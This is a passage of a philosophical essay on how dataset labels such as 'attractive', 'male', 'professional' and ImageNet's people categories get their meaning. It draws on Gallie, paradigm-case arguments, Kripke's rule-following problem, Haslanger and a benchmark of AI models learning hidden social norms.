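"Attractive" fits Gallie's account worst. Most people who disagree about a face don't think they have to defend their view against the other person's. The annotator who believes attractiveness lies in how someone moves and talks does think so, and in her case the concept is contested. But she and an annotator who cares about proportions needn't have derived their ideas from a shared example. They might both admire the same film star without treating him as the standard for attractiveness. They could also accept two separate words, such as "well-proportioned"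 and "charming", and lose little. Gallie's theory therefore gives no reason to insist that a dataset use a single label for both ideas.

"Professional" is the best candidate, at least when people use it as praise and not just for anyone who does a job for pay. Suppose a hospital manager tells a nurse that her visible tattoos are unprofessional, and the nurse replies that being professional is about skill and discretion. Both admire the same retired head nurse, who was skilled, discreet and immaculately neat. The manager thinks her neatness was part of what made her professional, while the nurse thinks it was incidental. They share an exemplar but weight its features differently. Using a separate word for each sense would satisfy neither of them, because the nurse wants to be professional.

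Evidence can help here, as Evnine describes. If old records show that the head nurse dressed as she did only because the hospital required it to prevent infection, the manager's case weakens. But a newly hired nurse might reject the exemplar altogether, saying that the head nurse merely had the manner of the people the hospital used to employ. She and the manager would still disagree about how to apply the word, but Gallie's condition would no longer hold between them.

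"Harmful" has the structure Gallie describes, but it isn't a term of praise. How harmful a reply is depends on how badly it could hurt someone, how likely this is, and how many people it could affect, and two careful annotators can weigh these differently. Both would agree that a reply advising someone to drink bleach is harmful. That reply is a clear case, but it isn't an achievement that either of them wants to carry on. In this respect "harmful" is closer to Väyrynen's "painful" than to Gallie's "democracy".

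Even so, new words wouldn't end the dispute over "harmful". Annotators could label replies separately as "severe if it happens" and "likely to happen", and they might agree on both. But when someone asks a chatbot how to pick a lock, it has to give the instructions or withhold them, and somebody must decide how to weigh severity against likelihood. The parties keep arguing because a single decision depends on the answer, and they would do so even if they shared no tradition.

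Pennanen's own account has more room for such cases. He bases essential contestability on how people use a concept to work out an answer to an important problem of living together, and to persuade others of that answer. He thinks that even a recent term like "sustainable development" can qualify. By this standard, "harmful" would be essentially contested when citizens argue about what chatbots should refuse to do, but not when an annotator applies a company's definition, because someone else has already decided how to weigh the criteria.

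## What can be proved by pointing at standard examples

The supporters in Gallie's championship accept the same example and still can't settle who follows it best. Other philosophers in the mid-twentieth century, however, argued that if people teach a word by pointing at standard examples, the word must apply to those examples, whatever arguments anyone brings against it. Philosophers call this the paradigm-case argument, because a paradigm case is a standard example. If it worked for every word, a face that everyone used to teach the word "attractive" would have to be attractive.

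*Paradigm Case Arguments* (Lynch 2019, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy) introduces the argument with a sceptic who denies that anyone ever sees people. In the street, this sceptic says, we see only clothes, faces and hands. If people undressed, we would still see only their surfaces, and if we cut them open, we would be looking at a corpse. The natural answer is that English speakers call looking at a clothed person in the street "seeing a person", and a teacher would use such a case to explain the phrase, so the sceptic has set a standard for "seeing" that nobody else uses.

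### The willing bridegroom

Norman Malcolm first presented the argument explicitly in 1942, and Antony Flew applied it to free will in the 1950s. Flew's example was a man who, under no social pressure, marries the woman he wants. We can explain "of his own free will" by describing such a man. Flew concluded that no theory about the causes of human action could show that nobody ever acts freely.

In its mature form, the argument has two premises:

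1. Some men marry the women they love and want to marry, without threats, pressure or compulsion.
2. Such marriages are standard examples of free action.

It follows that some actions are free. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, which is a fact about weddings. The second depends on how people use and teach the phrase.

In his early papers, Flew argued as if nobody could teach the phrase "free will" unless free actions existed. Ian Hacking later parodied him by arguing that we had to learn "free will" from examples, so the examples exist, so free will exists. The parody works against the early papers, but not against the version that makes the existence of free actions a separate premise. As Lynch points out, a teacher can use an imaginary example. The story of the willing bridegroom would explain the phrase just as well in a country where every marriage was arranged and compulsory,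 so the argument needs separate evidence that such bridegrooms exist.

### "Red", "miracle" and "spy"

Watkins (1957), in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, objected that the argument proves too much. "Miracle" is a meaningful word, so if a word could get its meaning only from real examples, miracles must have happened. But Watkins understood Flew to be sceptical about miracles.

People can learn the word "miracle" in other ways, even if no miracle has ever happened. Someone can define a miracle as an event that science could never explain, or describe an imaginary one, such as a man reviving after a month in the grave.

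Watkins therefore separated words like "red" from words like "spy". A parent can teach a child "red" by pointing to pillar boxes, but pointing to spies wouldn't teach anyone "spy", because a competent spy looks like everybody else. The learner needs a description, and whether a defendant fits it is a question of fact that courts could get wrong every time. Watkins thought "free will" belonged with "spy", because we can't tell that a bridegroom is free by seeing him smile, just as we can't tell that Leonardo's *The Last Supper* is original by looking at it, since a perfect copy would look the same.

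Some philosophers responded by limiting the argument to words that people can learn only from examples, usually colour words. But even this version has a gap. Donnellan (1967) notes in *Paradigm-Case Argument* that a teacher could apparently teach "red" with objects that merely look red, as long as the pupil didn't find out. White cups under a red lamp might do. He also imagines someone at a zoo who insists that the elephants are camels with false noses and padding. This person evidently knows what elephants look like, so he has learned something about the word from the display, but it hasn't proved to him that the animals are elephants.

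Watkins ended with a dilemma. If the marriages define "free action", then saying that the bridegroom acted freely only means that he acted as such bridegrooms do, which no sceptic denied. A psychiatrist who thinks an obsession drove the bridegroom to marry would also be contradicting himself, even though his claim seems like one that could be true. If the marriages only illustrate free action, any of them might turn out to be a poor illustration, and the debate can continue.

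A company that gives its annotators ten sample faces for "attractive" has the same dilemma. If "attractive" just means "like these ten", the company can't be wrong about the ten, but it has said nothing about them except that it chose them. If the ten are meant to illustrate what people already call attractive, an annotator can reply that the company chose badly.

### Good apples

People can disagree about whether an apple is good even when everything about it is in plain view, whereas a spy hides the facts that make him a spy. This kind of disagreement is the basis of another objection, which Donnellan credits to J. O. Urmson's essay "Some Questions Concerning Validity". Urmson observed that words such as "good" express approval or condemnation as well as sorting things into groups.

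Suppose a greengrocer teaches an apprentice which apples are good by showing her a basket of large, sweet, red ones. A customer agrees that the apples are large, sweet and red, and that everyone in town calls such apples good, but he thinks people should prize small, sharp ones that keep all winter. The greengrocer can't answer him by pointing at the basket.

Urmson was mainly concerned with reasoning from past cases to future ones. A sceptic about such reasoning can admit that the reasons we call good differ from those we call bad, and still ask why we should approve of the first kind. This question matters because communities can have bad standards. If a village teaches its children that "it rained after we danced, so the dance brought the rain" is a model of valid reasoning, a visitor can learn from this example exactly what the villagers call valid, but she doesn't yet have a reason to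 adopt their standard.

Examples can be good evidence that people agree on how to use an evaluative word without being any evidence that this use is justified. Given a basket of apples that a town calls good, an annotator can apply a descriptive label that reports what the town calls a good apple, but she needs more than those examples to say which apples deserve a prize.

Donnellan suggests that something similar may explain why the argument seems weaker for free will than for seeing tables. A sceptic about free will can accept that a willing bridegroom differs from one with a shotgun at his back. But she doubts whether the difference justifies praising or blaming people if earlier causes produced both men's choices. We could go on calling one marriage free and the other forced, but the words might no longer give us a reason to treat the two men differently.

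### The argument's best defence

Critics such as David Papineau have also attacked the second premise directly. They say we call ordinary actions free only because we wrongly assume that no past causes determined them. The marriages would then be like the "miracles" of a superstitious society, whose members point to their leader's sudden recovery and assume that a spirit caused it. The recovery happened, but it wasn't a miracle because no spirit caused it.

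Lynch replies that the critics have to show that ordinary speakers assume a free choice is one that nothing in the past determined. Someone who reports a miracle will readily admit to meaning that a god intervened, but someone who says that Debora married of her own free will may not admit to meaning that her choice was undetermined. The critics' definition also fails to explain how people use the phrase. Love can explain one man's "I do" as fully as fear explains another's, yet we call only the first man's marriage free.

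Defenders of the argument also reply, more generally, that using words is a practice, like a game. In chess, a move can be correct or incorrect according to the rule that bishops move diagonally, but the rule itself is neither, because it is just how people play. On this view, English speakers also follow a rule when they call certain situations "seeing a person". The rule makes some statements correct, and no argument could show that the rule is false.

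Malcolm's slogan for this was "ordinary language is correct language". He meant it to apply only where nobody is mistaken about the other facts, so it does not imply that the earth was flat when everyone called it flat. Suppose two people see an animal clearly, agree about all its features, and know that everyone calls such animals foxes. If one of them still insists that it is correct to call it a wolf, it is hard to know what he could mean.

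This is a strong reply for "fox" and "seeing a person". It is weaker for "good", because "everyone calls these apples good, but they aren't" makes sense even when the speaker knows all about the apples. Lynch partly concedes this, allowing that people can criticise a way of using words on practical, moral or political grounds, just as players can criticise a rule of chess for making the game too long. So a defender can hold that a practice determines which uses of a label are correct English, but that doesn't show that anyone ought to keep using the label that way.

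### 2, 4, 6, 8

Even undisputed examples leave open what to say about the next case. Saul Kripke saw a deep problem about this in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and presented it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). *Kripke against Kripkenstein* (Reinikainen, 2024) recounts one of his illustrations, an intelligence test that asks how to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8.

Most people will say 10, because they think the rule is "add 2", which makes the number in position *n* equal to 2*n*. But the following rule fits the four numbers equally well:

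2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)

The formula 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the first four positions, because one of the brackets is zero each time. In the fifth position, the product of the brackets is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, so the next number is 10 + 24 = 34. If we multiply the product by a constant *k*, the next number is 10 + 24*k*, which can be any number we like.

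The tester could add 10 to the series. This eliminates the rule that gave 34, but we can make a new rival by adding the bracket (*n* − 5) to the product, and we can do this again after every new example:

| Numbers shown | Next number if the rule is "add 2" | Next number under a rival rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 10 | 34 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 12 | 132 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | 734 |

Each example eliminates infinitely many rules and leaves infinitely many others, but adding examples is still useful. The numbers 2 and 4 fit both "add 2" and "double". If a pupil is considering only those two rules, a 6 as the next number shows that the rule is "add 2". However, the pupil didn't get this short list of possible rules from the numbers. Similarly, a picture of a wolf on grass can show that "wolf" doesn't mean "snow", though it can't show that the word doesn't mean "grey fur".

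It seems obvious that the tester, at least, knows which rule she meant. Kripke imagined a sceptic who asks what fact about her makes this so. Suppose that she has never continued the series past 1,000. The sceptic suggests that she has always meant "add 2 up to 1,000, then add 4", so that 1,004 comes next. This fits everything she has written. If she says that she had the words "add 2" in mind, the sceptic asks what she meant by "add", since all her earlier uses of that word fit more than one rule too. (Kripke's own main example was a made-up operation called "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5.)

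She might reply that she meant whatever rule she is disposed to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes two problems with this reply. People are disposed to give only finitely many answers, because some numbers are too large for any brain to handle. They are also disposed to make mistakes. A woman who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and we want to call this a wrong answer to an addition problem rather than the right answer for some other operation.

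### Shared responses

The sceptic concludes that nobody means anything by any word, a conclusion Kripke called "insane and intolerable". The answer he found in Wittgenstein appeals to the community. We say that a child means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with ours often enough, especially for easy sums, and when even her mistakes look like failed attempts at our procedure. Talking this way is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the way she does.

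Other philosophers think the sceptic goes wrong by assuming that people must interpret a rule before they can follow it. According to Alexander Miller, a trained person can apply a rule without interpreting it, and the training works because human beings respond to it in much the same way. Wittgenstein compared a pupil who writes 1,004 after 1,000 to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. Hannah Ginsborg adds that learners take their own responses to be appropriate, and can do so without first grasping a rule that makes them appropriate.

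Shared responses probably do not fully answer the sceptic, because a community has also given only finitely many answers, and some odd rule will fit them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about Ginsborg's proposal. Reinikainen argues that Kripke had severe reservations about the appeal to the community, and leaned towards the view that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state of mind that nothing simpler can explain.

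Still, shared responses explain why teaching by example usually works, and suggest when it won't. Wu and colleagues' two annotators hardly ever disagreed about eyeglasses, so a few pictures are probably enough to teach that label, but they disagreed about high cheekbones on about half the faces. If what a word applies to is determined by how people go on to apply it, then this is largely settled for "eyeglasses" but not for "high cheekbones". Collecting more faces on which everyone agrees wouldn't change this, because people would still disagree about the others.

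A company could drill its annotators on difficult faces until they all gave the same answers. This would create a practice, much as inventing a game creates rules, and a new annotator could be right or wrong by its standards.

### Hidden rules in a simulated café

AI systems also have to work out rules from examples. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this by placing models in simulated communities whose rules the models had to discover.

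Each community lives on a grid laid out as a public place such as a café or a library. The model controls a newcomer who has to run an errand there, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The other inhabitants are simple programs with errands of their own. The community has one hidden norm out of 50, such as "leave only by the left door", "move only on even-numbered turns" or "queue along a line that bends to the left". The norms are arbitrary, so that a model can't succeed by remembering how people behave in real cafés. Anyone can break the norm, but whoever does gets a red X that everyone can see. At least one inhabitant ignores the norm, which gives the newcomer violations to learn from.

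The model has 200 steps in the café to learn the norm, and it can revise a written statement of the norm during them. It then uses its final statement in new episodes, half of them in a different building. The researchers designed the new episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A model succeeds only if it finishes its errand without ever breaking the norm.

In the café, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of the test episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm rather than obeying it. People reached 88.0%, but this figure uses the best performance for each of 25 norms, so a typical person would probably do worse.

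The models' final statements often contained rules that were not part of the norm. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol divide each statement into separate rules and compare them with the real norm. Claude Opus 5 frequently listed four or more rules, though each community had only one norm. Of the rules it listed, 43% were neither stated nor implied by the norm, and another 29% repeated general instructions, such as to avoid collisions. In one case, it correctly described how to join and move along a queue that bent to the left, but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. The exact percentages are uncertain because a model classified the rules. Human raters checked the model's scores for the accuracy of whole statements, but not this classification.

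Given the number series, we should expect some additions of this kind. If nobody walks through a certain corner during the 200 steps, everything the newcomer sees fits both "queue this way" and "queue this way and keep out of the corner". Even a perfect observer couldn't rule out the second from those observations alone.

But the models also kept beliefs that the evidence had already ruled out, and a better learner could avoid this second kind of error. GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that nobody may move within six squares of someone from another group. It then watched other inhabitants make 173 such moves without getting a red X, and dropped the belief only after it was penalised for a move of its own. In general, the models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other inhabitants' violations, and hardly at all after watching permitted behaviour. People mostly reported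 learning from watching others, or from both that and their own mistakes.

A model can also pass the test after learning rules the community doesn't have. If it wrongly treats a corner as forbidden, it may take a longer route but still finish its errand without breaking a norm. The success rate would not reveal this error, just as high concept accuracy can hide that a model detects a cat's leg from the background.

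Li and colleagues could identify an added rule because they had written the real norm themselves. The hospital manager and the nurse who disagree about visible tattoos have no such text to consult. The manager thinks covering tattoos is part of being professional, and the nurse thinks the manager has added a rule.

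## Male, female and the ImageNet people categories

Annotators can mean different things by a label and never find out, because they apply it to the same images. CelebA's "male" label may be an example. The hospital manager and the nurse, by contrast, know that they disagree about what "professional" means.

"Male" did well on every test that Wu and colleagues ran. Their two annotators disagreed about it on only 23 of 1,000 faces. If each ticked the box for about half the faces, kappa is about 0.95, compared with about 0.25 for "attractive". The released labels conflicted on 12 of the 5,068 duplicate pairs, while random labels would have conflicted on about 2,500. The resulting inconsistency score of 0.005 is the lowest of all 40 attributes. When two people rechecked a sample and discussed their differences, they overturned 21 of 500 "male" labels and 1 of 563 "not male" labels.

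It is much less clear what the label means, and CelebA's documentation doesn't resolve the question. Wu and colleagues class "male" as an objective attribute, along with baldness and eyeglasses. Park and He treat it as a record of how an observer classified a person, and say their findings don't address anyone's biological sex or gender identity.

### Three meanings, one set of ticks

Suppose three annotators label the same thousand faces. By "male", the first means a person's sex, the second means how the person identifies, and the third means how the person looks. These match for most people, so the annotators would nearly always agree even if they could look up each person's sex and identity. But they can't, so the first two have to guess from hair, jaw, beard and clothes, which are also what the third is describing. All three will therefore probably agree even about someone whose sex,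 identity and looks don't match.

Wu and colleagues' recheck has the same limit, because the checkers also worked from pictures. CelebA's faces are also famous, so a worker might tick "male" for an actor in a wig and a dress if they recognised him, but leave the box blank if they didn't.

A table of prototypes for "male" would show which cues a model had learned. If half the rows were neckties, an inspector would know that something had gone wrong. But rows of stubble and short hair would fit whether "male" meant sex, gender identity or appearance. To tell these meanings apart, the inspector would need pictures of people for whom the three don't all match, and she would have to learn this from the people themselves.

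Some recent datasets make weaker claims about their labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which describes people in a huge collection of web pictures, labels only perceived gender and warns that systems relying on such labels can misgender people. It uses two categories, partly because annotators can rarely tell from a picture that a third applies. In FACET, an earlier collection labelled by hand, under 1% of the perceived-gender labels are "nonbinary". That figure measures how often annotators chose the label and is weak evidence of how many of the people were non-binary. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) took the majority vote of three annotators and acknowledged that its two categories left people out. Voting can resolve disagreements about how someone looks, but not establish a gender identity that none of the annotators could see.

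### What people think they are labelling

The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, distinguishes three concepts that can lie behind one word. The manifest concept is the one people think they are applying, the operative concept is the one that fits how they use the word in practice, and the target concept is the one that would best serve their legitimate purposes.

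Her example is a school district that counts pupils as tardy if they arrive after the 8:25 bell. One Wednesday when they were running late, her son told her not to worry, because on Wednesdays his teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after first period and marked anyone who had arrived by then as present. The manifest concept was arriving after 8:25, but in that classroom on Wednesdays the operative concept was arriving after about 9:00. A further question is what the school ought to count as tardy, if it should use the category at all.

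In CelebA, the manifest concept of "male" may well have been sex, while the operative concept was looking like a man to a labelling company's staff. The target concept depends on the use. A clinic that invites people for prostate screening needs to know about their bodies. Someone writing a letter needs to know how the recipient wants to be addressed. A researcher who suspects a nightclub doorman of turning away women needs to know how people look to the doorman, so a label of perceived gender suits her purpose. Haslanger (2015), in *Theorizing with a Purpose*, makes a related argument about sex itself, that explanations answer questions and the differences that matter between people depend on the question.

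Haslanger argues that gender and race are social positions. On this view, to call someone a white woman is to say that she has a place in systems of privilege and subordination because of how other people interpret her body. A just society would therefore no longer have white women, men, or members of any race. One objection is that hardly anyone means this by "woman". Haslanger replies that people can be mistaken about what their own words refer to. If most people in a town think "evergreen" means a plant with needles, holly can still be an evergreen, because the town's gardeners use the word for plants that stay green all winter.

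This is a good reply to anyone who treats speakers' beliefs as final. It doesn't show that "woman" refers to a social position rather than a biological kind, and Haslanger doesn't claim that it does. She also points out that a set of standard examples usually belongs to more than one type, so the rows of stubble and short hair can't determine what "male" means.

### Constructed but not arbitrary

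The fact that people made a category doesn't mean that anyone may decide who belongs to it. For example, a school district could have set the bell for 8:20 instead, so its cut-off is arbitrary in the sense that another would have worked as well. But once the rule is in force, a boy who arrives at 8:40 has broken it, whatever he thinks.

Haslanger calls a group an objective type if its members share something beyond appearing on the same list, and what they share can be a relation to other people. High-school graduates are one of her examples. Schools and examinations created the category, but a graduate is still a graduate even if someone doubts it.

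When an institution confers membership, its records can often settle a case. A letter of appointment, for example, shows that someone is a professor. Records are less conclusive when practice departs from the rule. Haslanger describes a university that allows an "incomplete" grade only to students who have handed in 80% of the work. Lecturers often give it to students who have done less, and each believes that the others follow the rule. The register shows who received an incomplete, but it can't settle whether a student with 60% of the work qualified for one, because strict lecturers will cite the rule and lenient ones the practice.

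Other categories depend mainly on how observers see a person, though a state can make even these look settled by recording them. *Excavating AI*, a 2019 essay by the media scholar Crawford and the artist Paglen, describes how apartheid South Africa sorted people into races by "appearance and general acceptance or repute". From about 1970, identity books linked to a central database recorded the result. Each entry recorded only an official's opinion of how a person looked and what others took the person to be. The state reclassified many people, some of them several times, though their ancestry had not changed. The categories were badly founded but still did enormous harm, so calling a category constructed doesn't mean that it is unreal.

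| Label | What could settle a disputed case | What example photographs would show |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | The university's records | Stereotypes, such as tweed and blackboards |
| Perceived gender | Asking a sample of observers | The cues that observers use |
| Gender identity | Asking the person | Nothing conclusive |
| Race under apartheid law | The register, until the next reclassification | What officials took each race to look like |

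### Perceived race and skin tone

Race labels in vision datasets usually record observers' impressions too. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) describes how companies produce them. Companies give their labellers a fixed list of categories, such as "White", "Hispanic", "African American", "Asian", "Indian" and "Ambiguous", and the labellers assign each face to one. Labellers with different backgrounds often disagree, so the companies monitor their consistency and retrain them. Retraining presumably increases agreement, but the increase is evidence that the retraining worked, not that the labels are correct.

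*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares the racial make-up of the faces that image generators produce with that of the United States. It uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the faces into White, Black, Asian and Hispanic or Latino. Human annotators disagreed with one another, especially about who was Hispanic, and the paper concludes that a perfect racial classifier is impossible.

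The reason to think so is even simpler for generated faces. They can have only a perceived race, because there is no real person to ask or whose ancestry could be traced. The census, however, relies largely on people's own answers, so a generator could seem to produce too few Hispanic faces partly because many people who call themselves Hispanic don't look Hispanic to annotators.

Skin tone is easier to define. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) labelled 3,564 people on a scale of ten tones. Annotators saw reference pictures of the tones beside each face, and a ten-page protocol forbade them to infer the tone from race or lighting. One expert labelled everyone, and other annotators relabelled a subset. They chose exactly the same tone only 38.8% of the time, but a standard measure of reliability was 0.939, where 1 is perfect. That measure penalises small differences only slightly, so most of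 the disagreements must have been small.

The reference pictures show what each tone means, so two annotators who choose neighbouring tones for a face are disagreeing about the same property. Reference pictures couldn't define "Hispanic" this way, because people disagree about whether looks, language, family history or a person's own answer should count.

### Labels that change people

Classifying people can also change them. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2006) calls this the looping effect and illustrates it with multiple personality. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose the condition. The first patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Talk shows and training weekends spread the idea of what a "multiple" was like, unhappy people came to fit it, and psychiatrists added the new behaviour to the list of symptoms.

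Hacking attributes this to five elements together, not to the name alone: the classification, the people, the institutions, the experts, and what the experts and the public believe. He claims that being a multiple was not a way to live and to experience oneself in 1955, but had become one by 1985. People can accept this claim whether they think the illness always existed or never did. He does not claim that the patients were pretending.

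Hacking gave up his earlier idea that such categories form a distinct class. *Capricious Kinds* (2020) discusses feedback in non-human kinds as well, and feedback that keeps a category stable. Haircuts may be an example of stabilising feedback. If parents cut their sons' hair short because that is how boys look, short hair remains a good sign that a child is a boy. A model trained on images of such children would learn a cue that is reliable partly because people already classify by it. Its prototypes would show short hair, but not why it goes with the label. If fashions then changed, the labels in an old dataset would still reflect the earlier ones.

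### From "trumpeter" to "kleptomaniac"

CelebA has a single "male" label, but ImageNet once had 2,832 categories of people. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million pictures that drove much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s. Its makers took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, used search engines to find pictures for each, and paid crowd workers to confirm that the pictures fitted the words.

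Crawford and Paglen found a child in sunglasses labelled a "failure" and a young woman on a beach towel labelled a "kleptomaniac". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, though the two don't look different. In 2019 the pair released ImageNet Roulette, an online program that applied the categories to any photograph a visitor uploaded. Smithsonian Magazine reported that it tended to describe white people by occupation or activity and often described people with darker skin only by race.

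This inspection of examples worked because anyone can see that a picture of a woman on a towel gives no reason to think she steals. Inspection is less effective when the pictures fit the label too well. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a review by ImageNet's own researchers, points out that search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word. A search for "Bahamian", for example, brings up people in traditional costume. An inspector would find every picture convincing but still couldn't use them to recognise a Bahamian in ordinary clothes.

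The review had two stages. In the first, 12 graduate students read the name and definition of each category and marked it as offensive, sensitive or safe. A sensitive word was one that could offend if misapplied, and the instructions gave "Asian", "Christian", "Woman" and "thief" as examples. The students were told to exclude a word when in doubt, and they flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), 438 of these were offensive in any context and 1,155 were only sensitive. People can therefore use nearly three-quarters of the flagged words without offence in the right setting.

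In the second stage, crowd workers rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 words brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Yang and colleagues averaged about nine ratings per word and recommended against training models on words that scored below 4, which left only 158. "Hobbyist" scored 1.20 and "rock star" 4.86.

But a word can be easy to picture and still name something that a picture can't show. "Daughter" got the top score of 5, though Yang and colleagues concede that nothing visible distinguishes a daughter from any other female person. They also mixed in 20 test questions to catch careless workers. For one of these, the supposedly obvious answer was that "male" is very easy to picture, so a worker who doubted this would have lost marks.

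A further experiment shows why accuracy would have been a poor guide to which categories to remove. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories and compared its accuracy with the ratings:

| Category | Ease of picturing (1–5) | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black belt | 4.4 | 92% |
| Bridegroom | 5.0 | 40% |
| Conversational partner | 1.8 | 20.5% |
| Ancient (a person who lived in ancient times) | 2.5 | 89% |

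The classifier did well on "ancient" because crowd workers had misapplied the label to many pictures of old artefacts instead of people, and it had learned to match their labels. Anyone shown example pictures would have seen this at once, but it was not visible from the accuracy figure.

Yang and colleagues also asked crowd workers to record the perceived gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 of the remaining pictures. They used the totals to show which groups were scarce, but decided not to publish the labels for individual pictures, because a wrong label could distress the person shown. This is a sensible use of imperfect labels, since a few mistakes hardly affect a percentage.

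### After the deletions

ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 categories of people from the official download, though the figures in the review imply 2,674. The subset of 1,000 categories that most researchers use didn't change. It contains only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players.

Crawford and Paglen had already argued that deleting offensive terms would not be enough, because every labelled picture of a person involves a decision about who gets to say what it means. Paglen also told Wired (2019) that copies of the data were probably still in circulation, and that taking down the original only made its biases harder to study. Luccioni and Crawford (2024) support his claim about copies in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, which examines 65 downloadable models trained on the full ImageNet. Twenty of these were newer than the cleaned version, but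 only one was trained on it.

Luccioni and Crawford also found "friend", "stranger" and "professor" among the 158 remaining categories, although a photograph can't show whose friend someone is. Their objection that the review never defines "safe" is only partly fair. The students had a definition, but it applied to words, and nobody asked whether the people in the pictures would mind being included. The "safe" category "birth", for example, contains graphic photographs of women in labour.

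The sharpest reply to the original essay came from Lyons (2020), who had helped create one of the datasets it criticised. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* defends that dataset, JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women's facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen had used JAFFE as their first example of a training set, before turning to ImageNet, and had written that it assumes a fixed link between a woman's expression and her true emotion. Lyons answers that volunteers posed the expressions for a psychological study, that JAFFE's makers never claimed the pictures showed felt emotions, and that other researchers only later used them to train software. He also objects that Crawford and Paglen exhibited the photographs without the women's consent, though they had criticised others for collecting faces without consent.

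Lyons's complaint about consent is serious but concerns their conduct, whereas his complaint about JAFFE affects their argument. "Posing anger" and "angry" can describe the same photograph, but the researchers who ran the session can vouch only that the person was posing anger. A critique that treats both as the same kind of label misses this difference. However, Lyons shares the essay's broader aims, and nothing he says justifies the label "kleptomaniac".

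Yang and colleagues suggest replacing labels such as "basketball player" with descriptions such as "a person interacting with a basketball", which are easier to defend because a photograph can support them, whoever the person is. This wouldn't help with gender, where people often want to know something about the person that no activity reveals. Luccioni and Crawford point instead to Casual Conversations, a dataset whose paid volunteers stated their own age and gender. These labels come from the right people, but a model trained on them would still have only the volunteers' appearance to learn from.

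## Professional dress and hair

The volunteers in Casual Conversations could state their own gender, but a job applicant can't establish that she is professional by saying so. She could mean that accountancy is her paid occupation, which an employer's records can confirm, or that she is conscientious and discreet, which her colleagues may dispute. If an annotator labeled her photograph "professional", we can't tell from the label which meaning the annotator had in mind, or whether the annotator judged her mostly by her hair.

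### Two senses of "professional"

Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed in 2013 that some words express "dual-character concepts", which have two sets of criteria, a list of concrete features and an abstract value that those features usually serve. For example, a scientist runs experiments and writes papers, normally to pursue knowledge. People can therefore say that someone who does all this without pursuing knowledge is a scientist in one sense but not a true scientist.

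*Are there really any dual-character concepts?* (Phillips and Plunkett, 2023) describes the main test for such concepts. Participants read about George, who runs experiments for a company but doesn't care whether he finds the correct answers. They then rated two statements: that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and that ultimately he is not truly a scientist. For words like "scientist", the average rating was slightly above the midpoint for both statements. Participants also read about Laura, who fills prescriptions at a pharmacy and warns customers about dangerous combinations of drugs, but only for the pay. For words like "pharmacist", they accepted the first statement and rejected the second.

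"Professional" seems to be a dual-character word, since "he's a professional, but not a true professional" makes sense, although it was not among the twenty that Knobe and his colleagues tested. The value behind it is hard to state. One colleague might say that Laura isn't a true professional because she doesn't care about her patients, while another might say that doing careful work without caring is what makes her one. Guillermo Del Pinal and Kevin Reuter argue that the second sense of a role word concerns a person's commitment to the role's idealised function. Their account helps with "scientist", but "professional" covers many roles, and people may idealise each of them differently.

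Pennanen, in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, connects this research to Gallie's disputes over a shared ideal. If a recruiter calls a solicitor professional because he practises law, and a client disagrees because the solicitor lies, they can stop arguing once they notice they are using the word in different senses. The hospital manager and the nurse with tattoos can't end their dispute this way, because both use the word for the ideal and disagree about what it requires. Pennanen thinks that dual-character and essentially contested concepts have a similar structure, in which an underlying value holds a set of features together. He doesn't claim they are the same, and he warns that people who disagree about the value itself may no longer share a concept.

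Phillips and Plunkett doubt that a special kind of concept is involved. In three studies of 100 people each, they produced or removed the pattern by changing the story. When a table of contents had the wrong titles and page numbers, people tended to say that it was one in a sense but not truly one, though "table of contents" was supposed to be an ordinary term. When a soldier was merely quarrelsome and bad at finding his way, people simply called him a soldier. The third study described Greg, who paints fashionable pictures purely for money. Some participants read that other artists were gossiping about him in a café, and others read that tax lawyers were deciding who should handle his file. The version they read affected whether they used "artist" in two senses.

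The last result matters to anyone collecting labels, whichever view of concepts is right. An annotator who sees only a portrait and the word "professional" has to guess whether to answer as the tax lawyers would or as the artists would.

### How hair changes the ratings

Annotators given only a portrait may judge professionalism by hair. In *Hair penalties*, Opie and Phillips (2015) edited photographs of two Black women so that each appeared with an Afro, with dreadlocks and with straight hair. Each participant saw one of these pictures, or one of a White woman with straight hair, and answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

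| Raters | Question | Afro or dreadlocks | Straight hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 200 people, mostly White | How professional is she? (higher is better) | 4.93 | 5.74 |
| Study 2: 254 White people | Is her appearance wrong for corporate America? (higher is worse) | 2.59 | 1.71 |
| Study 2: 256 Black people | Same | 3.10 | 1.68 |
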